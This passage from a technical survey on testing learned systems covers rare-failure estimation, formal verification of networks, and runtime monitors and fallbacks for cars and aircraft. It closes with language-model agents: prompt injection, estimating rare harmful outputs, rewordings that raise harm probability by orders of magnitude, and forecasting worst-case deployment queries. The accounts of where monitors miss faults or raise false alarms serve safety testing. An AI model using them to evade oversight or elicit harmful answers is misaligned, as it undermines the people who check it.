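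Splitting works only if the chosen measure rises or falls gradually on the way to failure. Suppose half of the collisions happen because the network fails to detect pedestrians under one rare pattern of street lighting. If the simulator fixes the lighting at the start of a run, the copies cannot change it. The first 1,000 runs will almost certainly not include that pattern, so the later stages won't either, and the tester will again report too low a rate with a small error bar.

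### Weaker agents as a guide to stronger ones

A tester needs some idea of where the dangerous situations are to sample them, but a good policy produces very few failures to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) instead learned from the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same policy. Training produces these versions anyway, and they fail much more often.

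They trained a neural network on the records of these failures to predict f(x), the probability that the policy fails from starting situation x. To find a failure, their program drew a batch of starting situations at random, ran the policy on the one with the highest prediction, and repeated this until the policy failed. To estimate the failure rate, it drew situations at random, kept each with probability √f(x), and corrected for this selection with importance weights. The square root is the best choice when the outcome also depends on chance events the tester cannot control. If one situation is four times as likely as another to cause a failure, it should then appear only twice as often, relative to how often each occurs in reality.

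The absolute size of the predictions hardly matters. If the weaker versions fail 100 times as often as the final one but from the same kinds of starting situation, every prediction is 100 times too high, and the sample still contains the same proportion of each kind of situation.

The tests used a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The first two rows below give medians over five trained policies. The last two show how many runs it took for the estimate to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

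| | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, plain sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, guided | 5 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the rate, plain sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the rate, guided | 750 | 15,000 |

Training the humanoid took fewer than 300,000 runs. Plain testing would have needed about 330,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so a developer who used as many runs for testing as for training could easily have concluded that the policy never fell.

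For the humanoid, guidance reduced the amount of testing needed to find a failure by a factor of about 3,100, but reduced the amount needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of only 34. Estimating the rate takes more testing because the estimate has to represent all the kinds of failure in the right proportions, while a search can stop at the first failure.

The guided method also helped with choosing between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different points in its training. With plain sampling, 36 of them had not failed by the end of the test, so those 36 could not be ranked. The guided method selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one plain sampling selected.

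The method assumes that strong and weak versions of a policy fail in similar situations. Uesato and colleagues say it is insufficient if the final policy's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. A simpler method, which only repeats the starting situations that caused failures during training, ran into this problem. It usually found a humanoid failure in about 10,000 runs, but one of the five policies had learned to handle all of those situations and still failed in others.

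Uesato and colleagues measured the true failure rates separately, with 5 million plain runs for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. The guided estimates agreed with those rates, which is the best evidence that the guided method did not miss an important kind of failure. That check would be impractical for a system that fails once in a billion hours, which is the kind of system for which testers would want to rely on the method.

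### Driving systems

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied importance sampling to a whole driving system, including the neural networks that process its sensor data. The method adjusted the sampling distribution q as simulations showed which traffic situations led to accidents. In a simulated motorway setting, it estimated the accident probability 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling.

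Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, reported making testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at the moments when these were most likely to cause an accident, and corrected the results with importance weights. Most moments in ordinary traffic are harmless, so they removed these from the training data and joined up the critical ones, which gave the learner far more useful information per example. They tested a real automated car on two test tracks, where it reacted to simulated traffic overlaid on the physical road.

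The same method will show a larger speed-up over plain sampling on a safer car, because plain sampling wastes more runs when failures are rarer. These speed-ups therefore do not show that one method is thousands of times better than the other.

Researchers had mostly tried these techniques on simple driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports their first use on a commercial self-driving truck system. Plain sampling found no failures. Adaptive stress testing, the search for likely failures described earlier, did find some, as did a method that uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate samples by gradually removing noise. The researchers then looked for patterns of sensor noise common to the failures, which could help engineers find the cause. These results show that the methods can find rare failures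 even in a mature system, but finding failures does not by itself give an estimate of how often they occur.

### Newer ways to choose the samples

Recent work tries to reduce the risk of missing a failure region. The cross-entropy method starts with a mild definition of failure, fits q to the situations that meet it, and tightens the definition step by step. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) points out that the estimate becomes less stable when there are several separate failure regions. The method in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) uses a mixture of distributions to cover such regions, and it accurately estimated probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵ in numerical examples. The examples were general engineering problems rather than trained policies, and aircraft require failure rates far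 below 10⁻⁵.

When each simulation takes a lot of computation, testers can fit a faster approximation to the results so far and use it to decide where to sample next, as in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026). Like the classical methods, this works best when the simulator returns a continuous score, such as a distance, that crosses a threshold at failure. Uesato and colleagues had only a record of whether the policy failed, so they used weaker versions of the policy instead.

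*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee for a limited number of samples: the estimate is within a given distance of the true failure probability, with a given level of confidence. Such guarantees usually depend on the largest possible weight. In the glare example, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for deriving them, gives a 95% upper bound of about 7.8%, nearly 400 times the estimate. The bound is very loose, but unlike the ordinary error bar, it allows for crashes that did not appear in the sample.

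### Whose frequencies?

Even a perfect sampler estimates only how often the system would fail if situations occurred with the assumed frequencies p(x). If glare actually occurs in one scene out of 100, as it might on a road that runs towards the setting sun, the car in the example crashes ten times as often as estimated.

Importance sampling has an advantage here because the tester can correct the weights without running new simulations. With the new frequency, each crash in glare gets a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.002, and the estimate becomes 0.002. This works for any condition that the tester recorded and sampled often enough, but not for conditions that the simulator leaves out.

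Miles on real roads have the same limitation. The cities in Waymo's data have no appreciable snow, so the 271 million miles provide hardly any evidence about driving in it. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that a program's reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. Failure frequencies also mean little if an enemy chooses the inputs.

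### Proof instead of sampling

Formal verification covers every input in a stated region, so it does not need frequencies. The tester specifies the region and a property that the output should have there, and a program called a solver looks for an input that violates the property. The solver proves the property if it shows that no such input exists, and any violating input it finds is a counterexample for the tester to investigate.

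A very small network shows how this works. It has one input x between 0 and 10, two ReLU neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x − 4), h₂ = max(0, 6 − x), y = h₁ + h₂.

The property is that y is always at least 1. Each neuron is either on (its output equals its sum) or off (its output is zero), which gives four cases.

| h₁ | h₂ | Values of x | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 4 to 6 | (x − 4) + (6 − x) = 2 |
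| On | Off | 6 to 10 | x − 4, so at least 2 |
| Off | On | 0 to 4 | 6 − x, so at least 2 |
| Off | Off | None | |

Within each case, the network is a linear formula, so the solver can find its smallest output exactly. The output is never below 2, and the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

The number of cases doubles with every neuron, so the collision-avoidance networks described earlier, with 300 hidden neurons each, have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) cases. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that avoids examining most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver temporarily allows a ReLU neuron's input and output not to match, and corrects them as it runs. It splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when these corrections are not enough, which for many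 neurons never happens.

The solver could analyse networks ten times larger than earlier tools could. It proved, among other properties, that the networks do not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, within stated ranges of distance and speed. It also found an input on which one network violated another expected property. Sampling could not have proved the first result, however many inputs were tested, and might have taken a very long time to find the violation.

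Network size is still an obstacle. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and some checks on these small networks took hours or did not finish. Newer solvers first calculate rough limits on each neuron's output and split cases only where the limits are too loose. They can handle much larger networks, but mostly for small input regions. In the example above, if x is between 0 and 3, the first neuron must be off and the second on, so there is nothing to split. The larger the region, the more neurons could be in either state. *Conv-Reluplex* extends the original method to convolutional networks, the type that early image classifiers and driving networks used.

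For most learned systems, writing the property to be verified is the harder problem. The inputs of the collision-avoidance networks are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can describe "an intruder straight ahead" with a few inequalities. Nobody can write a similar formula for all images of a white trailer against a bright sky. Researchers therefore usually verify that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel of one particular photograph changes slightly. This result is useful for that photograph, but it does not extend to a different trailer, and if the original answer was wrong, it shows only that the network gives the same wrong answer for the slightly changed versions.

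Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof applies to a formal description of the product, not to the product itself. The solver treats numbers as exact, while the aircraft's computer rounds them, so an output very close to the limit could still cross it. The proof also takes the inputs as given, so it does not protect against delayed sensor readings like those described earlier.

Testers can combine proof with sampling when the required behaviour can be stated as a formal property. Suppose a solver proves that the network never violates the property in a region containing 99% of encounters. Testers can then draw every test case from the remaining 1%. If 3,000 tests there produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000 for those encounters and one in 100,000 for all encounters. Sampling from all encounters would take 300,000 tests without a failure to reach the same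 overall bound. The 99% is itself an estimate, though, and if the unproven region accounts for 3% of real traffic instead of 1%, the overall bound is three times higher.

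## Testing the monitor and the fallback around a learned system

Even after testing and proof, there are rare inputs on which nobody knows what a network will do. Designers can limit the harm through runtime assurance, which means adding separate components that take control from the network before it does something dangerous. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known form, the Simplex architecture. A primary controller, such as a neural network, proposes an action. A monitor checks whether the action is safe, and if it isn't, a switch gives control to a simpler backup controller, the fallback.

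The primary controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### One switch from start to finish

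The monitor has to act while the fallback can still work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, that has not crashed yet but can no longer stop in time. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the term "recovery region" for the states from which the fallback can always keep the system safe.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry that its driving network has failed to recognise. The fallback brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and full braking starts 0.3 seconds after the monitor's decision. At speed v, the car needs

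0.3v + v² / (2 × 8) = 6 + 25 = 31 metres.

The monitor checks ten times a second, so the car can travel another 2 metres before the next check. The designers add 2 metres more for sensor error, and the monitor switches to the fallback at 35 metres or less.

| Time | Distance to lorry | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | The network holds its speed and the monitor allows it |
| 1.2 s | 36 m | The monitor allows it for the last time |
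| 1.3 s | 34 m | The monitor switches to the fallback |
| 1.45 s | 31 m | Last moment at which a switch could have worked |
| 1.6 s | 28 m | Full braking begins |
| 4.1 s | 3 m | The car stops |

The calculation depends heavily on the assumed braking. If a wet road reduces deceleration to 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 46 metres to stop. After a switch at 34 metres, it would hit the lorry at about 11 metres per second, even though the monitor's code worked as specified.

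Designers also have to decide when the network gets control back. If the monitor in this example returned control as soon as its distance rule allowed, at about 2.5 metres per second, the network could accelerate towards the lorry again. Auto GCAS avoids this problem by holding its manoeuvre until the flight path is clear.

### How well the classical methods transfer

The monitor and the fallback should be the easiest parts of a learned system to test with classical methods. The distance rule is written code with a specification, so a tester can use a mutation tool to delete the 0.3v term and check whether any test fails. Fault injection is also a natural choice because engineers devised it to test protective mechanisms such as monitors.

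The monitor and fallback should work whatever the primary controller does, so the tester can replace the network with a short program that commands full throttle, swings the steering from side to side or sends nothing. This way, the tester doesn't have to find the rare inputs on which the network fails. Ballista-style exceptional values are also useful. If the distance is NaN, the rule "brake if distance <= 35" never brakes, while "brake unless distance > 35" does.

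Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the protection gets no harder as the primary controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. This could save a lot of testing. Suppose the network causes a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours, and a tester creates 3,000 such situations, all of which the fallback handles. By the 3/n rule, the fallback fails in at most about one in 1,000 of them, which means at most about one accident in a million hours. Showing this by running the whole system would take three million hours without an accident. But the 3,000 situations must resemble those the network actually causes, and retraining may change these.

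The Department of Defense warns that runtime assurance also creates new ways to fail. In its guidebook, it asks testers to check that the monitor recognises trouble in real time, that the system switches quickly to the fallback and back, and that the fallback performs adequately in the situations where it takes over.

Fault injection has exposed serious weaknesses in the protection around learned systems. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, corrupted radar, camera and car-sensor data in a simulation of openpilot, a program that steers a car and keeps its distance from the one in front. The faults they timed for risky moments caused 1,316 hazards, such as leaving the lane. The software gave no alert in 402 of these (30.5%) and gave alerts in 656 runs where no hazard followed.

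A monitor can also miss faults because its specification is too narrow. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Tsai and Hariri injected faulty route commands that made a simulated car skip a checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or run short of fuel. A Simplex-style monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, and the car completed its mission in 44% of 108 runs, the same rate as with no monitor.

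Tsai and Hariri's own monitor also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission, and raised the success rate to 73%. In all 30 remaining failures, the fallback took over but the mission still failed. They therefore blame the fallback more than the detection, although they count detection as late or missing in nine of the 30.

These results support the claim that the classical methods transfer well to written monitors and fallbacks, in that they find defects. The results do not show that the specification covers everything that matters. The claim is much weaker for monitors trained on data.

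### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

The rule for the lorry is a physical limit. Similar monitors can check speed or altitude, reject sensor readings outside a plausible range, and check for a regular signal that each component is still running. However, a distance limit cannot help if the software that measures distance fails to detect the lorry, so designers also use out-of-distribution detectors, which score how unfamiliar an input is and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

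The simplest score is the network's confidence in its top answer, with an alarm if it is too low. A second kind measures how far the network's internal activations lie from those recorded in training, much as surprise adequacy does. A common version is the Mahalanobis distance,

s(x) = min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ,

where e(x) holds the activations for input x, μ_c is their average for class c in training, and Σ describes how they vary together. Dividing by Σ makes a given distance count for more in directions where the activations normally vary little.

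Reconstruction error needs no access to the driving network. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, present SelfOracle. It relies on an autoencoder trained to rebuild images of normal driving, which tends to rebuild unfamiliar scenes badly. The score is the average squared difference between the original image x and the rebuilt image x′,

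d(x, x′) = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

over all n pixel values. To set the threshold, they fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the scores from normal driving. In their example it has shape 15 and rate 392, which gives an average score of 0.038. A designer who accepts false alarms on 1% of normal images would set the threshold at about 0.065, and one who accepts 5% would set it at about 0.056. The score is averaged over several images so that a single odd one does not trigger an alarm.

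### Missed failures and false alarms in driving tests

Stocco and colleagues trained three driving networks in sunshine, then ran them in simulated darkness, rain, snow and fog. They divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds and counted an alarm as correct if its window ended at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The table shows results for their variational autoencoder, one of the two best versions of the monitor.

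| | 5% setting | 1% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted | 405 | 294 |
| Failures missed | 121 | 232 |
| False alarms in unusual conditions | 1,027 | 619 |
| Share of failures predicted | 77% | 56% |
| Share of these alarms that were correct | 28% | 32% |
| False-alarm rate in normal conditions | 4.6% | 0.2% |

The introduction to their paper gives a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions alongside the 77%, but the detailed results give 4.6%. An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows, so a 4.6% rate would mean about 55 false alarms an hour on a sunny day. The stricter setting would give two or three an hour but miss nearly half the failures. Some of the false alarms in unusual conditions may have been reasonable warnings about weather the car happened to get through.

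*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared ensembles with SelfOracle, dropout and ThirdEye on 265 simulated failures, and ensembles gave better results. An ensemble is several copies of the driving network, each trained from a different random start, and the score is the variance of their steering angles. Dropout runs a single network many times with random neurons switched off. ThirdEye uses information about which parts of the image most influence the network.

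| Detector | Predicted 1 s ahead | 2 s ahead | 3 s ahead | Alarms that were correct, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100% | 98% | 88% | 79% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |

Some of the failures came from mutants of the driving network, which went off the road in ordinary sunshine. SelfOracle predicted only 41% of these failures three seconds ahead, while the ensemble of ten predicted 87%. This makes sense because SelfOracle examines only the images, which were normal in these cases.

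The figures probably overstate the performance of all the detectors, since Grewal and colleagues report each one at the threshold that worked best on the same test data. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how much uneventful driving the test includes, and real driving includes far more of it than the test does.

### Where detectors fail

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that low confidence and unusual activations are poor signs that an input is unfamiliar. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has a feature that separates dogs from cats. They tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that let 95% of familiar images through. On average, the confidence-based detectors also let through more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

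Distance scores fail when the network has not learned the features that would reveal the difference. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to tell cats from dogs. When they then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The usual remedies help only partly. Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs works mainly for inputs similar to those examples, and in one experiment it reduced accuracy on altered but recognisable images by over 10%. Larger models do better, but even the activations of the largest one tested did not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues also argue that uncertainty about the weights, which ensembles try to measure, shrinks as a model is trained on more familiar data, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist.

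The two studies measured different things, so this result need not contradict the good results for ensembles in driving. Grewal and colleagues predicted failures of fairly small networks, mostly in bad weather, while Li and colleagues tried to recognise images from new classes. Predicting failure is more useful for safety, because a car that drives well in its first snowfall doesn't need its fallback, and a car can still crash in a scene that looks familiar.

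More recent results for robots are also poor. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested five out-of-distribution detectors on π0.5, a policy that controls a robot from images and instructions. The detectors' balanced accuracy was between 0.54 and 0.70, where random guessing would score 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures they flagged and the share of successes they did not flag.

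Inputs can also become unfamiliar suddenly or gradually. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) contrasts a lighting failure in a warehouse with the slow growth of plants around a farm robot. Testers need to inject gradual drift as well as sudden faults, because a detector that compares each image with those from the last few minutes could miss a change that takes weeks.

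### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs but also 5% of familiar ones. Out of a million inputs, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flag 49,995 of the 999,900 familiar ones.

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
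| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | 49,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,090 |

The chance that an alarm is real is

95 / 50,090 ≈ 0.2%,

or about one in 527. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%. If the detector caught only 40% of unfamiliar inputs, as in the confidence tests by Li and colleagues, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

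A monitor that raises a false alarm on 5% of images would do so every two seconds on average if the camera takes ten images a second. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce the rate to 0.0125% if the images were independent. But successive images are nearly identical, so a shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next two.

An operator who has checked several hundred false alarms has good reason to expect the next one to be false, and may react slowly or switch the detector off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from this that an automatic recovery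 would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

If the fallback takes over automatically, a false alarm can cause an accident. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason may be hit from behind. Testers should measure false alarms over long periods of normal operation and count the accidents that the fallback causes as well as those it prevents.

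### Systems without a safe fallback

A car can usually stop, although stopping in a tunnel or a fast lane is itself dangerous. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, but Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it could circle in clear airspace, and that a spacecraft could move to a safe orbit. Both need enough room and fuel to get there.

Some situations have no usable fallback. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. A tester has to check that it stays inactive in these situations, and should also measure how much of the operating time they take up, since the aircraft lacks this protection during them.

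Two limits can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, a system with separate monitors may avoid the ground first and cross the airspace boundary. Testing each monitor alone would not reveal this conflict.

The fallback itself can be a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks the fallback during operation instead of verifying it in advance. The system simulates the fallback's plan before it accepts a command from the primary controller. If the plan ends in a safe state, the system stores it and accepts the command. Otherwise it follows the last safe plan it stored. Mehmood and colleagues proved that their architecture is safe and used it to prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, even though the networks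 sometimes gave unsafe commands. This guarantee depends on the simulation, and Hobbs and colleagues note that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the simulated plan gets longer.

Many systems rely on a person as the fallback. When openpilot lost its radar or camera data in tests by Rubaiyat and colleagues, it alerted the driver and stopped controlling the car without slowing it down first. When alerts preceded a hazard, they came 2.7 to 6.1 seconds before it on average, depending on the scenario. Drivers typically react in 1.8 seconds, but some alerts came later than average, and a driver who isn't watching the road also needs time to work out what is happening. People who supervise weapons face the same difficulty.

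### Faults that defeat both controller and monitor

If the distance sensor in the lorry example freezes at 60 metres, the network continues at the same speed and the monitor never switches to the fallback. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that conventional redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, which are common in learned components. It favours backups that use different algorithms or sensors.

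A small share of common faults can cancel most of the benefit of a good fallback. In the earlier calculation, the network caused a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours, and the fallback failed in one of 1,000 such situations. If 5% of the dangerous situations come from a sensor fault that also blinds the monitor, the accident rate per hour is

0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00005.

That is one accident in about 20,000 hours, instead of one in a million. A tester who only replaced the network with a program that sends dangerous commands would miss this, because the sensor would have worked in every test. The tester also has to inject faults into everything the controller and monitor share, including sensors, clocks and power supplies.

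A second sensor helps only if the software uses it properly. Openpilot measured the distance to the car in front with both radar and camera, but its speed control relied mainly on the radar, and correct camera data did not prevent collisions when the radar was wrong. Heavy rain or snow may also degrade both sensors at once, so testers should include conditions that affect several sensors together.

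A fault can make the fallback itself dangerous. If the navigation system reports the wrong attitude, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore require it to stay inactive when a system it depends on has failed. A tester can inject a navigation fault to confirm that it does, but should also check that the pilot receives a warning, because Auto GCAS will no longer prevent a crash.

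## Testing language models that act as agents

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a score to every token that could come next. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a program that runs code. The model writes a request to a tool, other software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until the task is finished. The policy observes the text so far, and its action is the next request.

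### What changes for the tester

An agent's input can be any text, including instructions, web pages and error messages, whereas each of the 45 collision-avoidance networks takes only five numbers with known ranges. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, a prompt of only 20 tokens can take about 5 × 10⁹³ forms, so a tester cannot cover the inputs with a grid of test points. Instructions and tool results also arrive in the same stream of text, so an agent can treat a sentence on a web page as an instruction. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection.

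The same input can also lead to different actions, because the software usually picks each token at random, using the softmax probabilities described earlier. It first divides the scores by a setting called the temperature. At a temperature near zero, it always picks the top-scoring token, but at higher temperatures it sometimes picks others. Two runs without the fault might then differ, so one golden run is not enough for fault injection. The tester has to compare failure rates with and without the fault instead. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, the tester needs about 430 runs of each kind.

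People use these models far more often than anyone can test them. If an action has a probability of one in a million and people use the model a million times a day, the action will happen once a day on average, with a 63% chance of happening at least once on any given day. It would take about three million tests in which the action never occurred to bring the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability down to one in a million.

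### Rare outputs from random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two ways of estimating probabilities too small to detect with a test set. They fed eight kinds of random text, including hexadecimal strings, Python code and Spanish words, to three small language models with one, two and four layers. The models always output the top-scoring token, and the task was to estimate how often this would be a particular token.

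To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have missed a given token.

Their first approach was importance sampling. It draws inputs from

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(M_t(x)/T),

where p(x) is the real probability of input x, M_t(x) is the model's score for the target token, and T controls how strongly the search favours high scores. One version adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other takes a random walk through whole texts, replacing one token at a time, which lets it find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

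The second approach extrapolates from the model's internal activations and never has to find an input that produces the target. It records the activations just before the output for n inputs, and splits each record into a part aᵢ along one direction chosen for the target token and a remainder bᵢ. If the two parts are independent, any a could have occurred with any b, so n records give n² artificial ones. The estimate is

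(number of pairs i, j for which aᵢ + bⱼ produces t) / n².

Suppose the target appears only when two parts of the input, a and b, both take values that each occur once in 1,000 inputs. Among 65,000 inputs, about 65 will have the required a and about 65 the required b, but probably none will have both. Pairing every a with every b gives 4.2 billion pairs, of which about 65 × 65 produce the target. That is a rate of one in a million, which is correct if the parts are independent.

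Wu and Hilton report average squared errors on a logarithmic scale. The table converts these into factors, so 5 means an estimate was typically about five times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve fitted to the gap in scores | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4 | 6 | 7 |
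| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling did better in this comparison, but the scoring helped it. The methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, which has infinite error on this scale, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Someone testing a real system would not know those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test with an error measure that stays finite at zero, so no adjustment was needed. Importance sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens, while recombined activations gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

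Their third method applies splitting to the activations. It fits a distribution to the recorded activations and moves samples from it towards the target in stages. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombined activations did better because they tended to overestimate. A tester might reasonably prefer that bias for a catastrophic behaviour, since an estimate of zero for something that happens once in a million uses would be far more dangerous than a false alarm.

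Extrapolation may also work where a search is impractical. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating its bits as random.

Neither approach comes close to measuring how a working agent behaves. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and the output was a single token, which a developer could block. Harmful behaviour by an agent usually takes many steps, each of which may look ordinary.

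### Rare answers to the same question

Those experiments used random inputs and a fixed response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead fixed the input and sampled the responses. They gave each of 313 harmful requests to five models 10,000 times, without trying to trick the models, and used another model to judge the answers.

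| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, top-scoring tokens only | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Asking each question only once would miss most of this. However, the last column depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even for a perfectly safe model. Olmo's low figure suggests the judge's error rate was lower, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of the rarest "harmful" answers may still have been misjudged.

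Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the answers to avoid taking 10,000 samples for every request. They shifted a model's internal activations to make a less safe version, then sampled answers from it. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Estimating a probability of about 10⁻⁴ took 500 samples. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which 10,000 plain samples cannot confirm.

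Rewording a request without intent to deceive could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one question put to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings. Plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers much sooner. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

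The experiments covered single answers from models that do not reason at length first. Angell and colleagues show how to extend the method to conversations by multiplying the weights of all the turns, with a simulated user writing the other side. Long tasks would make those weights extreme. If the altered model were twice as likely as the original to take each of 50 steps, the weight for the whole sequence would be 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. A few unusual sequences could then dominate the estimate.

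### Forecasting the worst query in deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the most dangerous queries in a small test to forecast the worst outcomes of a much larger deployment. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that it produces a given harmful behaviour. These probabilities differ between queries even when no answer in the test is harmful, and the few queries with the highest probabilities usually account for most of the risk.

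Their method converts each probability into a score

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then for large scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The tester fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n queries should be roughly the one that only a share 1/n exceeds, so setting S to 1/n gives the forecast

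ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

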